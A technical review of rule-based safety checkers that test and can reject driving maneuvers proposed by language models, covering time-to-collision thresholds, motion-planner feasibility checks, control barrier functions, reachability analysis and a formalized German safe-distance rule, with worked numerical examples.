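# Rule-based safety checkers over language models that choose driving maneuvers

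## How a language model drives and where the checker sits

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Since 2023 researchers have connected both kinds to cars, mostly simulated ones, to see whether the models' general knowledge helps with driving. In most of these systems, the model picks a *maneuver* at each decision step. A maneuver is a high-level choice such as keeping the lane, changing to the left lane or braking. A conventional controller then turns that choice into steering and acceleration.

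A safety checker is a separate program between the model and the controller. The model outputs a *proposal*, either one maneuver or a ranked list of several. The checker tests the proposal before the car acts on it and can block it, which is called a *rejection* or, in some papers, a veto. If nothing in the proposal passes, the car carries out a *fallback*, a preset safe action, usually braking in its own lane.

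### One decision from start to finish

Much of this research runs in highway-env, an open-source simulator of simple multi-lane roads. The Farama Foundation's *Highway* page describes the default task as a 40-second run on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. The driving program earns reward for speeds between 20 and 30 m/s and for keeping right, and loses reward for a collision. The Farama Foundation lists five "meta-actions" that the program can send instead of working the pedals and wheel directly: LANE_LEFT, IDLE, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER and SLOWER. Each lane or speed action changes a target lane or a target speed, and built-in controllers then bring the car to that target. IDLE leaves both targets unchanged. Some actions are not always available. For example, a car in the rightmost lane cannot move right.

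The simulator holds the position and speed of every car, and a short program uses a template to turn these into sentences. A vision-language model can also take camera images. *Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reproduces one decision made from a text description. The text describes a vehicle, veh7, about 40 m ahead in the same lane at 18.1 m/s, while the model's own car (the *ego vehicle*) travels at 16.7 m/s. The prompt defines the permitted actions and instructs the model to consider idling first and to look carefully at the target lane before any lane change. The model answers "idle" because the vehicle ahead is pulling away, so holding speed is safe, and because staying in its lane respects the rule against frequent lane changes.

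A checker examines that answer before it reaches the controller. To do this, it needs a definition of "idle" that it can compute with. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) defines it as staying in the current lane with an acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s² in either direction. FASTER means staying in the lane and accelerating by more than that. LANE_LEFT means ending up in the left lane within the planning horizon, whether the car speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. The checker then looks for a way to satisfy the definition without hitting anything. If it finds one, the controllers execute the maneuver for a short fixed interval, 0.2 seconds in *SANDRA*'s highway-env tests, and the cycle repeats with a new description.

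Systems differ in how they respond when the checker rejects a maneuver. Lin and colleagues ask the model for three ranked options at the start and try them in order. Other systems query the model again within the same decision, adding the reason for the rejection to the prompt. This is called a *re-query*. When no options are left, the system uses the fallback. None of highway-env's five actions is an emergency stop, so Lin and colleagues made one by increasing the braking force of SLOWER.

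### The first systems

In *Drive Like a Human* (July 2023), Fu, Li and colleagues connected GPT-3.5 to highway-env and claimed to be the first to show that a language model could drive. The safety tests in their system are part of the model's own reasoning. GPT-3.5 calls tools, which are small programs that list the available actions, find the vehicles each action would affect, and report whether the action is safe with respect to them. In one example, the ego vehicle follows a slower car, veh4, in the rightmost lane. The tools report that accelerating could lead to a collision with veh4, that idling is safe, and that moving left is safe with respect to veh1, a faster car in the lane to the left. GPT-3.5 chooses to move left, explaining that the new lane gives it more flexibility.

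In this design, GPT-3.5 plans which tools to call and evaluates the results itself, and no separate program can overrule its final answer. It passed a little over 60 percent of its runs without any training on the task, which is a respectable start for a text model but still poor driving.

LanguageMPC followed in October. Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, paired GPT-3.5 with a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly computes the cheapest sequence of movements over a short horizon, executes the first one, and computes again. "Cheapest" refers to a cost function with terms for following the reference path, for smoothness and for safety. The language model picks the reference path, nudges acceleration and steering toward values it prefers, and selects the weights of the terms. The safety term is

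C_saf = w_saf · Σ (d_i − d̂_i)²

where d_i is the distance to vehicle i, d̂_i the desired distance, and w_saf the weight. This is a soft constraint. Driving too close costs something, but a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it, and the controller never rejects anything.

The language model also sets a mask that deletes the vehicles it judges irrelevant from the controller's input. If it masks a car by mistake, the controller's term for keeping the ego vehicle away from other vehicles no longer includes that car. Sha and colleagues recorded no collisions with their system in four of five scenarios. In the fifth, emergency obstacle avoidance, they recorded three, compared with eight for the controller alone and between seven and eleven for four learned policies. This is a clear improvement, but crashes still occurred in the kind of situation where one would want a hard limit.

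### Why add a checker

Lin and colleagues give three reasons not to trust the model's choice. Language models hallucinate, and may act on a gap in traffic that does not exist. They are poor at judging vehicle dynamics, meaning what a car at a given speed can still do in the next few seconds. And they take traffic rules into account only implicitly, through training text or a line in the prompt, so no rule is guaranteed to affect a particular decision.

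In *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran Drive Like a Human as the baseline for their own system, which has a planner-based checker. The baseline crashed in four of five trials, around the 30th to 50th of 300 control steps. In the other trial, a call to the language model failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the crashes to a heuristic safety rule that ignores how vehicles move. This evidence is limited because the team ran only five trials, had a competing system, and had added uncertainty about other cars' positions. But Lin and colleagues show a similar failure in DiLu, a language-model driver with a memory of past mistakes. DiLu misjudged how its braking would affect the distance to the car ahead and ran into it at the eighth step.

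All of these drivers used GPT-3.5 or models of the GPT-4 generation. Two benchmarks from 2026 give little reason to expect that newer models can manage without a checker, although neither tests a model that chooses from a list of maneuvers.

For *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited real camera recordings so that a pedestrian or a stationary car blocked the road, between half a second and two seconds ahead at the recorded speed. They tested six recent driving models on these scenes, all of which output a trajectory, a planned path with timing. Most of the plans ran into the obstacle. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, and even there 62.01 percent of the plans were unsafe. Excluding cases where braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the models' gains over ignoring the obstacle. Two of the models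 write out their reasoning before they plan. For pedestrians, they usually wrote, correctly, that the car should slow down or stop, but then planned too little braking. A conventional controller that carries out a chosen maneuver avoids this mismatch, but someone who checks a trajectory model by reading only its reasoning could miss it. Extra training may fix the weakness. After a short round of it on edited scenes, ReCogDrive's safety score was 41.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the model had ignored the obstacle, compared with 0.5 points before.

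ReactBench-AD is an *open-loop* test. The recording does not react to the model's decision, so an error cannot grow or be corrected by a late reaction. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out each decision, and the next scene depends on it. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares 15 open-source vision-language models in both ways. Its closed-loop part has 100 urban scenarios and a score that multiplies route progress, safety and efficiency, so a failure in one lowers the whole score. Gemma-3 27B had the highest average, 12.6, and twelve of the fifteen models scored below 5. ReasonDrive, a model specialized for driving, scored highest at predicting what other road users would do next (78.9 out of 100) but only 4.2 in closed loop, so a good open-loop result did not guarantee a good closed-loop one. These models had to produce raw control signals, which is harder than picking one of five maneuvers,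 so the low scores do not carry over directly to highway-env.

### What does the testing

The simplest checkers are hand-written thresholds, such as a minimum gap or a limit on some measure of how close the situation is to a crash. They take little computation and are easy to read. They can also account for a surprising share of a system's safety. An experiment archived with *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of traffic made up of language-model drivers, ran 22 vehicles at a density of 95.7 per kilometer. With the full safety layer, which forces a car down to 0.5 m/s when the gap ahead falls below 0.2 m, there were no collisions. With a softened layer there were 84, and with a minimal one 7,848. This was a single run, and the 7,848 presumably counts the same contact many times, since there were only 22 cars. The layer also overrides speed directly rather than rejecting maneuvers. Even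 so, a clean collision record for the whole system would be very weak evidence of the language model's good judgment.

A second language model can do the testing instead. *SARAD* (2026) trains a small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that a given action in a given situation ends in a collision. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, predefined safety rules replace the driver's decision. Such a predictor can learn patterns that no engineer wrote down. But only the threshold and the replacement are rules, and the estimate comes from another learned model, which can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

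Other checkers compute how the car would move. Wang and colleagues pass the maneuver to a motion planner and accept it if the planner can find a collision-free trajectory. A simulator can do much the same by simulating the next few seconds of the maneuver. Formal methods go further and aim for a proof. Lin and colleagues calculate the positions and speeds the car could reach during the maneuver, remove those that could lead to a collision or break an encoded traffic rule, and reject the maneuver if none remain. The proof is valid only if its assumptions about the other vehicles are correct.

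A risk warning in the prompt belongs in none of these classes, even when it uses the same number as a threshold check, because the model can ignore it. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), for example, instructs the model to treat any time to collision below 2 seconds as dangerous. The two models in that study, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, were instead too cautious. They chose to idle or slow down even when the road ahead was clear, and Gemma3-12B's speed score dropped to 0.05 on one highway task. A checker would not have corrected this, because it can only block dangerous maneuvers.

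*A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) uses both a warning and a check. The prompt includes a "safety reminder" that a certain vehicle poses a collision risk within one to two seconds, which can influence the model's choice but not determine it. After the model has chosen, a separate routine forecasts the vehicles' trajectories for two seconds. If any two overlap, the routine always adds a diagnostic message and the new state to the prompt and calls the model again.

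*HighwayLLM* (Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah, 2024) reverses the roles by using a language model to check a reinforcement-learning policy, a program that learned lane changes by trial and error. The policy chooses between moving left, moving right and staying in the lane. The language model receives the traffic situation but not the policy's choice, and makes its own. The car changes lane only if the two agree. On recorded traffic from the highD dataset, the average number of collisions fell from 3.84 to 0.28 and the average speed rose from 100.8 to 111.3 km/h, but each decision took 2.89 seconds, compared with 0.002 for the policy with its ordinary speed control. The language model cannot start a lane change that the policy did not choose. It can still approve a bad one, and unlike with a written rule, there is no way to work out beforehand when it will.

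### The simplest check: time to collision

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Wang and colleagues include this formula in their prompt, and a checker can compare the same quantity with a minimum. If the car ahead is 30 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. This is above a minimum of 2 seconds, so IDLE passes the check.

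When both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 8 m, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and IDLE passes under any limit. Yet the ego vehicle covers those 8 m in about a third of a second. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the hardest braking that Lin and colleagues allow their own ego vehicle, the time to collision falls below 2 seconds only after 0.58 seconds, when the gap is 7.0 m and the closing speed is 3.5 m/s. Even if the ego vehicle then brakes equally hard with no reaction delay, the closing speed stays at 3.5 m/s and the cars touch two seconds later. The formula assumes that both cars will keep their current speeds, so the time to collision drops below 2 seconds only when too little room is left to stop.

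One remedy is to add a second measure, time headway, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. Here it comes to 0.32 seconds, which exposes the tailgating. *Acceleration Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment* combines the strengths of both measures in a single metric that also covers sideways movement, and reports better precision and recall than time to collision on recorded driving. For a proposal such as LANE_LEFT, though, the checker has to establish whether the car can get into a gap between two moving vehicles and whether the gap will still be there when it arrives. It can't tell this from the distance to the car ahead in the present lane, so it has to work out the car's movement, which a motion planner does anyway.

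## Testing a maneuver by asking whether a motion planner can carry it out

A system can reject a maneuver if a motion planner fails to find a collision-free trajectory for it. Wang and colleagues tried this in December 2023. In the first of their two case studies, GPT-4 chooses a target lane, and a model predictive controller searches for a safe trajectory in that lane. The car follows the trajectory if the controller finds one; otherwise, the system rejects the lane and prompts GPT-4 to choose again.

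The road is a one-way, three-lane highway in highway-env. GPT-4 reads a short text that gives each nearby car's position, whether it is faster or slower than the ego vehicle, the time to collision with it, and what its driver seems to intend. GPT-4 then chooses the left, middle or right lane and gives its reasons. The controller works toward that lane for five control steps before GPT-4 chooses again.

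### How the controller tests a lane

LanguageMPC also used a model predictive controller, but it treated the distance to other cars as one of several terms in the function it minimized. Wang and colleagues make that distance a constraint, which a trajectory must satisfy however good it is otherwise. Their controller has a model that predicts the car's position and speed from its acceleration and steering, an objective that ranks trajectories, and constraints that rule some of them out. When the constraints rule out every trajectory, the problem is *infeasible*.

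The controller minimizes

−x_end + Σ ‖u_{i+1} − u_i‖

where x_end is the car's position along the road at the end of the planning horizon and u_i is the acceleration and steering at step i. Getting far ahead makes the first term small, and changing the controls gently keeps the second small. Neither term rewards distance from other cars, so safety depends entirely on the constraints.

The trajectory must obey the model of the car, stay between the road edges and lie in GPT-4's lane. It must also keep clear of other cars. For each of them, a prediction module gives an interval [a, b] of positions along the road at every future step, and a similar interval across the road. Wang and colleagues assume that the true position always lies inside. This is a simple form of *set-based prediction*, which covers every position another car could reach under stated assumptions. A *most-likely prediction*,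 by contrast, is a single expected path. For each car whose predicted lane is the chosen one, the ego vehicle's position x must satisfy

|x − a| ≥ L and |x − b| ≥ L

where L is a minimum distance.

Without GPT-4, the controller would have to choose the lane itself. The cars it must avoid at each step depend on its lane at that step, so the lane becomes another unknown, with the value 0, 1 or 2. A solver can improve a trajectory gradually by making small changes to acceleration and steering, but it can only change the lane number in whole steps. This makes the problem *mixed-integer*, and the solver may have to compare many lane sequences. Over ten steps there are 3^10 = 59,049 of them, although a real car could drive very few. GPT-4's answer fixes the lane and leaves only the continuous unknowns, but the controller won't find a better lane if GPT-4 chooses a poor one.

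### Gaps in the printed constraints

The paper does not specify the time steps at which the ego vehicle must be in the lane GPT-4 chose. If this condition applied from the first step, every lane change would be infeasible, because the vehicle starts in its old lane. The cars in the experiment did change lanes, so the condition presumably applies later or more loosely. But then the ego vehicle spends the first part of the maneuver in its old lane, while the safety constraint covers only cars in the new one.

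Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a truck doing 22 m/s, and GPT-4 names the empty left lane. At these speeds the gap closes in 2.5 seconds. The objective rewards getting ahead, and as printed, no constraint prevents a plan that hits the truck before the car has left the lane. Wang and colleagues remark that the version with a free choice of lane was often infeasible in practice, and the missing constraint may be relevant here too. The solver may have failed to find solutions that existed, or fixing the lane may have made the problem easier partly by dropping cars that the ego vehicle still had to avoid.

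The two distance conditions also allow some unsafe positions. If L = 5 m and another car's predicted interval runs from 100 to 130 m, a position of 115 m satisfies both conditions because it is 15 m from either end, yet the other car could be exactly there. A correct constraint would require x to be at most a − L or at least b + L. The printed version is equivalent to this only while the interval is narrower than 2L, here 10 m. If the other car's speed is uncertain by 2 m/s in either direction, the interval grows by 4 m every second and reaches 10 m within 2.5 seconds. To enter the middle of the interval from behind, the ego vehicle would have to cross the forbidden strip around a, which the constraint would probably catch if the time steps are short, but it could still enter from the side by changing lanes.

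The paper resolves neither problem. Wang and colleagues argue that the system is safe because the intervals contain the true positions and the fallback covers infeasible cases, but this holds only if the constraints also exclude the whole interval and cover every relevant car. Their code is on GitHub, where it last changed in January 2024 according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and it may well handle both cases correctly. Anyone who builds a checker from the printed equations should correct the equations first.

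### Braking when no lane passes

A planner that finds a trajectory now may not find one a moment later. Control engineers use the term *recursive feasibility* for the guarantee that a planner that finds a solution at the start will find one at every later step. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (2024) tests a planner designed to have this property in simulated lane changes. The planner slowed down and fell in behind every predicted path of the other car, and it remained feasible whenever it was feasible at the start. An ordinary planner cut in between two predicted paths and made more progress. It never became infeasible in these scenarios either, so the tests show the guarantee's drawback, slower progress, more clearly than its benefit.

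Wang and colleagues offer no such guarantee. If a lane change becomes infeasible halfway, GPT-4 can abort it. If no lane passes, the fallback keeps the car in its lane and applies an acceleration of

−(v_e² − v_l²) / (2 · (x_l − x_e − ε))

where v_e and v_l are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, x_e is the ego vehicle's position, x_l is the nearest position the car ahead might have, and ε is a safety margin. With the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the car ahead at 25 m/s, a gap of 40 m and a margin of 5 m, this gives

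−(900 − 625) / (2 · 35) = −275 / 70 ≈ −3.9 m/s²

or firm braking. The same number has a useful interpretation. If both cars braked at 3.9 m/s² until they stopped, the ego vehicle would end up exactly 5 m behind the other. If the car ahead kept its speed instead, about 0.36 m/s² would be enough to hold the margin, so in that case the formula is very cautious.

The fallback is less cautious when the speeds are equal, because the numerator is then zero and the ego vehicle does not brake, however small the gap. In the earlier example of two cars at 25 m/s with 8 m between them, it would keep tailgating. If the car ahead then braked at 6 m/s², the required braking would quickly rise, reaching about 5 m/s² after a tenth of a second. But the formula has no upper limit. In the example with speeds of 30 and 25 m/s, a gap of 20 m would require 9.2 m/s², well over the 6 m/s² that Lin and colleagues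 allow their ego vehicle.

The fallback also ignores the car behind, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They justify this by saying that the ego vehicle usually drives faster than the others, which follow a standard car-following formula. That makes a rear-end collision unlikely while the ego vehicle is pulling away, but the fallback runs when it is braking, perhaps hard. A distracted human driver might also react more slowly than the simulated one.

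### Five episodes with GPT-4

Wang and colleagues ran five episodes of 300 control steps each, with a maximum speed of 40 m/s. GPT-4 made more than 300 decisions without a collision, and the ego vehicle averaged 34.3 m/s. The baseline, Drive Like a Human, crashed in four of its five trials.

Five episodes without a crash are little evidence of how safe the system was, because one that crashed in 45 percent of all episodes would still get through five in a row about one time in twenty. The speed comparison is even weaker, because different versions of the paper give the baseline's average as 31.9 and 25.0 m/s, and most of the baseline's trials ended early in crashes.

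The paper doesn't report how many maneuvers the checker rejected. With one decision for every five steps, 1,500 steps require 300 decisions, so "more than 300" may mean that GPT-4 occasionally had to choose again, but that is a guess. Without a count of rejections, we can't tell whether the checker prevented crashes or GPT-4 simply chose reasonable lanes. A feasibility check also lets pointless lane changes through. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4 change lanes when both lanes were clear, once because the middle lane offered "more operational space."

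### Helping a lane change along before rejecting it

Later systems still used a language model to choose maneuvers and left the motion calculations to a planner. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a language model schedules five model predictive planners, one each for keeping the lane, changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right, accelerating and decelerating. The stated reason for this division is to keep a probabilistic model from directly producing safety-critical numbers.

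Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, kept this division too but criticized how Wang and colleagues use rejection. The language model chooses maneuvers less often than the controller plans, so a sensible lane change can fail the check because the car is slightly out of position at that moment, even though speeding up or slowing down a little might make it possible. Repeated rejections can also leave the car stuck behind slow traffic while the model keeps proposing the same maneuver.

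When a lane change is infeasible, their system therefore solves an intermediate problem that keeps the constraints of the current maneuver and adds a penalty for violating those of the new one. This moves the car toward a state where the lane change is feasible. If the lane change is still infeasible after 50 such steps, the system rejects it, returns to the previous maneuver and reports the rejection to the model.

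The feasibility test takes the acceleration and steering that the controller planned one step earlier and checks whether they would satisfy the new maneuver's constraints. This is faster than a full search, but the planned inputs may fail where others would have worked. The test also uses most-likely prediction, assuming that every other car keeps its speed, and it covers 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, or one second, which is less than a normal lane change takes. Atsuta and colleagues concede that the test is not strict and report no problems with it. Their solver can't enforce hard constraints either, so a violation adds a penalty of 100 to the cost. A large penalty usually has the same effect, but it doesn't provide the guarantee of feasibility that they claim.

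They tested the system in 30 runs of 50 seconds on a congested three-lane road, with GPT-4o as the model. They wrote in the prompt that the passengers were in a hurry. GPT-4o chose to change lanes 133 times. Of these lane changes, 124 passed immediately, seven went ahead after help, and two were rejected. There were no collisions. When GPT-4o's choices went to highway-env's built-in controllers, which don't plan around other cars, 26 of the 30 runs ended in a collision. With the planner but without the intermediate problem, rejections rose from two to 17 and the car covered less distance.

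Atsuta and colleagues then removed the instruction about safe distances from the prompt. Lane changes that needed help rose from 7 of 133 to 52 of 158. GPT-4o made much worse choices without the instruction, but the planner compensated for them, and the system still had no collisions.

### Control barrier functions in LA-RL

A planner can also enforce safety without ever rejecting the model's choice. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LA-RL*, published in December of that year, combine a small language model with a planner that uses *control barrier functions*. A barrier function h measures the car's safety margin. It is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At each time step k, the planner must choose controls that satisfy

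h(x_{k+1}) − h(x_k) ≥ −γ · h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

where x_k is now the whole state of the car. Rearranged, this is h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x_k). The margin may shrink, but only by the fraction γ in each step. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches a negative one, as long as the planner can satisfy the condition and its predictions are right.

For the car ahead, Shu and colleagues define the margin as

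h = |x − x_i| − α·v − r

where |x − x_i| is the distance to that car, v is the ego vehicle's speed, α is a positive coefficient and r is a fixed safety distance. The term α·v demands more room at higher speed, much like a minimum time headway. A second barrier function keeps the car a minimum distance to the side of vehicles in the neighboring lane. It applies only when such a vehicle is close enough along the road to matter.

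The value of γ determines how early the car reacts. With γ = 0.1, a margin of 20 m may shrink to 18 m in one step and to 16.2 m in the next, so the car has to start slowing down while there is plenty of room. Shu and colleagues use 0.8, which permits a drop from 20 m to 4 m in one step of 0.2 seconds, faster than any gap closes in ordinary traffic. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, and ignoring the speed term, the margin shrinks by 1 m per step, so the condition takes effect only when less than 1.25 m of margin is left. A plain rule that h must stay above zero would take effect at 1 m, so with these settings the barrier adds little to an ordinary distance constraint. The car can still slow down before the margin gets that small, because the planner looks ahead ten steps, or two seconds.

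In LA-RL, the maneuver comes from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 135 million parameters. It reads a description of the traffic much like the one GPT-4 receives. The model doesn't write an answer, because an added network turns its internal output into probabilities for changing left, keeping the lane and changing right. Shu and colleagues trained this network and the model's last layer by reinforcement learning in highway-env. They rewarded speed, overtaking and useful lane changes, and penalized collisions and short times to collision. LA-RL is therefore closer to a learned driving policy that takes text as input than to a general-purpose model that answers a prompt.

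Its planner handles infeasibility with *slack variables*, which let it violate a barrier condition but add a penalty to the objective. When the planner of Wang and colleagues would report that no safe trajectory exists, this one returns the least bad trajectory, so there is no rejection to count or to report to the language model. The planner also does not strictly guarantee safety, despite the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title, because the barrier condition does not hold when the slack is in use.

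Shu and colleagues have a practical reason for accepting this. They compare LA-RL with two older systems whose planners have no slack. The older systems completed 32 and 29 percent of their runs in light traffic, and 0 and 2 percent in dense traffic. Shu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to planners that slowed down too late or found no solution. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed or the problem became unsolvable, so some failures may not have been crashes.

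In 100 runs of 60 seconds at each traffic density, LA-RL completed 100 percent in light traffic, 98 percent in medium traffic and 84 percent in dense traffic. The closest competitor in light traffic, a reinforcement-learning policy without a language model, completed 94 percent but almost never changed lanes, while LA-RL changed lanes about four times per run. In separate 30-second runs on four- and five-lane roads, LA-RL succeeded 97.5, 92.5 and 80 percent of the time as density increased. For the same three settings, Shu and colleagues report 80, 72.5 and 45 percent for Hybrid-Driving, which combines a language model with a knowledge graph and driving rules.

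These results are far better documented than five episodes with GPT-4, but they don't isolate the effect of the barrier functions. No reported variant removes them, or replaces the language model with an ordinary network while keeping the same planner. The most relevant variant lowers the penalty for using slack. Success fell to 90, 87.5 and 77.5 percent on the four- and five-lane roads, and average speed rose by roughly 1 m/s. Shu and colleagues conclude that the slack mechanism is crucial for safety. But both versions had slack, and the one with a lower penalty for violating its constraints failed more often, which is better evidence for enforcing the constraints strictly.

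## Testing a maneuver with reachable sets and formalized traffic rules

A motion planner can fail to find a safe trajectory for a maneuver even when one exists. Reachability analysis avoids this problem because it covers every position and speed the car could have. If all of them involve a collision at some moment, no safe trajectory exists under the assumptions of the calculation.

In SANDRA, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2025, each of the model's three ranked options combines a longitudinal action (what to do with the speed) and a lateral action (which lane to be in). A program translates the first pair of actions into a logical formula, adds formulas for the traffic rules, and computes the set of states that the car can reach while satisfying all of them. SANDRA accepts the pair if this set contains at least one state at every time step up to the planning horizon. Otherwise,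 it rejects the pair and tests the next one. The fallback runs if all three pairs fail, the connection to a cloud-based model drops, or the model answers too late.

Four longitudinal actions (KEEP, ACCELERATE, DECELERATE and STOP) and three lateral ones (FOLLOW-LANE, LEFT-LANE and RIGHT-LANE) make at most twelve pairs. The prompt leaves out lanes that don't exist. With so few pairs, the checker could test all of them without a language model. The model's contribution is to rank the pairs, which matters when several are safe and a passenger has asked, for example, to drive faster.

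The check works for any source of proposals. Xiao Wang and Althoff apply online reachability analysis to a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning because the policy, like a language model, has no safety guarantee of its own.

### Writing a maneuver as a formula

A maneuver takes time, so its definition has to specify when each condition must hold. Lin and colleagues do this with *linear temporal logic over finite traces*. A trace is the sequence of the car's states at successive time steps, and a finite trace stops at the planning horizon. The logic's operator G ("always") requires a condition to hold at every step of the trace, and its operator F ("eventually") requires it to hold at at least one step.

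ACCELERATE combined with FOLLOW-LANE becomes

G(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in_lane(current lane))

where a is the car's acceleration and ∧ means "and". LEFT-LANE becomes

F G(in_lane(left lane))

F G requires the car to stay in the left lane from some step until the trace ends. With F alone, a car that swerved into the left lane and straight back would satisfy the formula. STOP has the same form, F G(in_standstill), where a standstill is any speed within 0.1 m/s of zero.

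On a finite trace, F G requires only that a condition hold at the last step, because it then holds from that step to the end. LEFT-LANE therefore passes if the car is in the left lane at the last step checked. A car counts as "in lane" if any part of it overlaps the lane, so a car straddling the line satisfies FOLLOW-LANE and LEFT-LANE at once.

A car two meters wide, centered in a four-meter lane, has to move one meter sideways to reach the line. This takes about 0.7 seconds at 4 m/s², the sideways acceleration the check permits. The collision test covers the whole car wherever it is, so the loose definition doesn't cause the test to miss a crash within the horizon. But when SANDRA accepts LEFT-LANE, it has shown only that the car can start to enter the lane, not that it can complete the change.

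### Computing the reachable set

The *reachable set* at a given time step contains every state the car can reach at that step by a collision-free path that satisfies the formula. A state consists of position and speed, both along and across the road. Lin and colleagues let the car accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s² and drive at up to 30 m/s.

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 20 m/s in a single lane, 10 m behind a car doing a steady 14 m/s. After two seconds, the rear of that car is 38 m ahead of where the ego vehicle's front bumper started. The three longitudinal actions give these ranges for the bumper, before the checker removes collisions:

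| Action | Reachable positions after 2 s | What remains behind the other car |
|---|---|---|
| ACCELERATE | 40.4 to about 52 m | nothing |
| KEEP | 39.6 to 40.4 m | nothing |
| DECELERATE | 28 to 39.6 m | 28 to 38 m |

ACCELERATE and KEEP have empty sets, so the checker rejects them. For DECELERATE it removes the last 1.6 m and continues from the rest.

Real roads add sideways movement and more vehicles. *CommonRoad-Reach* (Irani Liu, Würsching and colleagues) describes the open-source toolbox that SANDRA uses to compute reachable sets. One of its methods represents the reachable positions as rectangles, each with the speeds possible there. At every step, it moves each rectangle forward according to the model of the car, then merges and recuts overlapping rectangles to limit their number. It repeatedly halves any rectangle that touches an obstacle until the pieces are clear or smaller than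 a set size. Finally, it calculates which speeds are still possible in the remaining rectangles.

In *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking*, Lercher and Althoff give an algorithm that checks the traffic-rule formula while the reachable set is growing, so it can discard many rule-breaking states early. It splits the set only where it must to decide whether the formula holds.

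Computing the exact set is usually infeasible, so SANDRA computes an *overapproximation*, a larger set that certainly contains the exact one. If the larger set is empty, the exact set is empty too, so the maneuver has no safe execution and rejecting it is correct. If the larger set is not empty, the exact set still might be, so the test can't prove that accepting the maneuver is correct.

Much of the excess comes from the model of the car. Irani Liu and colleagues treat the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, even sideways from a standstill. It can brake as hard as possible while also swerving as hard as possible, although real tires have to share their grip between the two. The researchers chose this model because its reachable set always contains that of a more detailed one, which a sound rejection requires.

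Lin and colleagues nevertheless call a maneuver verified when its overapproximated set stays non-empty. They describe the approximation as tight, so wrong acceptances may be rare, but a non-empty set does not prove that a safe path exists. A trajectory planner can show this by finding a specific path inside the sets that a realistic car could drive. SANDRA can pass the sets to such a planner, which then searches a smaller space and finishes sooner. In the highway-env tests, however, the simulator's built-in controllers carry out the accepted maneuver. These controllers do not receive the sets, so they might steer the car outside them even when a safe path exists.

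### The German safe-distance rule

§ 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO) generally requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A court can decide after an accident whether the distance was large enough, but a checker needs a numerical minimum distance before the maneuver.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other German highway rules into formulas. They collected the rules from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and restated each one precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could review it. They then defined each rule's terms mathematically and combined them into a formula.

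SANDRA uses three of these rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. Besides following posted limits, the car must be able to stop within the distance its sensors can see, respect the limit for its vehicle type, and drive slowly enough to brake smoothly for a lower limit ahead.

The required distance is

d_safe = v² / (2b) − v_lead² / (2b_lead) + v · t_d

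where v and v_lead are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, b and b_lead are the hardest braking each can manage, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, the second is that of the car ahead, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake.

If both cars are doing 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, and the braking limits are 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10 m/s² for the car ahead, this gives

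400 / 12 − 400 / 20 + 20 · 0.4 = 33.3 − 20 + 8 ≈ 21.3 m

Lin and colleagues use the same reaction time and braking limit for the ego vehicle, but they assume the car ahead can brake at 12 m/s². Its braking distance then falls to 16.7 m, and the required gap rises to 24.7 m. In the tailgating example, both cars travel at 25 m/s with 8 m between them. This passes any limit on time to collision, but the rule requires a gap of 36 m.

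The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it has to assume that the car ahead brakes harder. An ego vehicle that is closing in then keeps closing in until it stops, and the gap is smallest at the end. If the ego vehicle braked harder, it could hit the other car while both were braking and still, by the formula, stop behind it. Maierhofer and colleagues state this assumption. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Rizaldi and Althoff proved their safe-distance condition correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

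Such a proof can't determine which braking limits to use. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which gives a following distance of 7.0 m for two cars at 20 m/s. With Lin and colleagues' values, the same sentence of German law requires more than three times that distance, mostly because they assume weaker braking for the ego vehicle.

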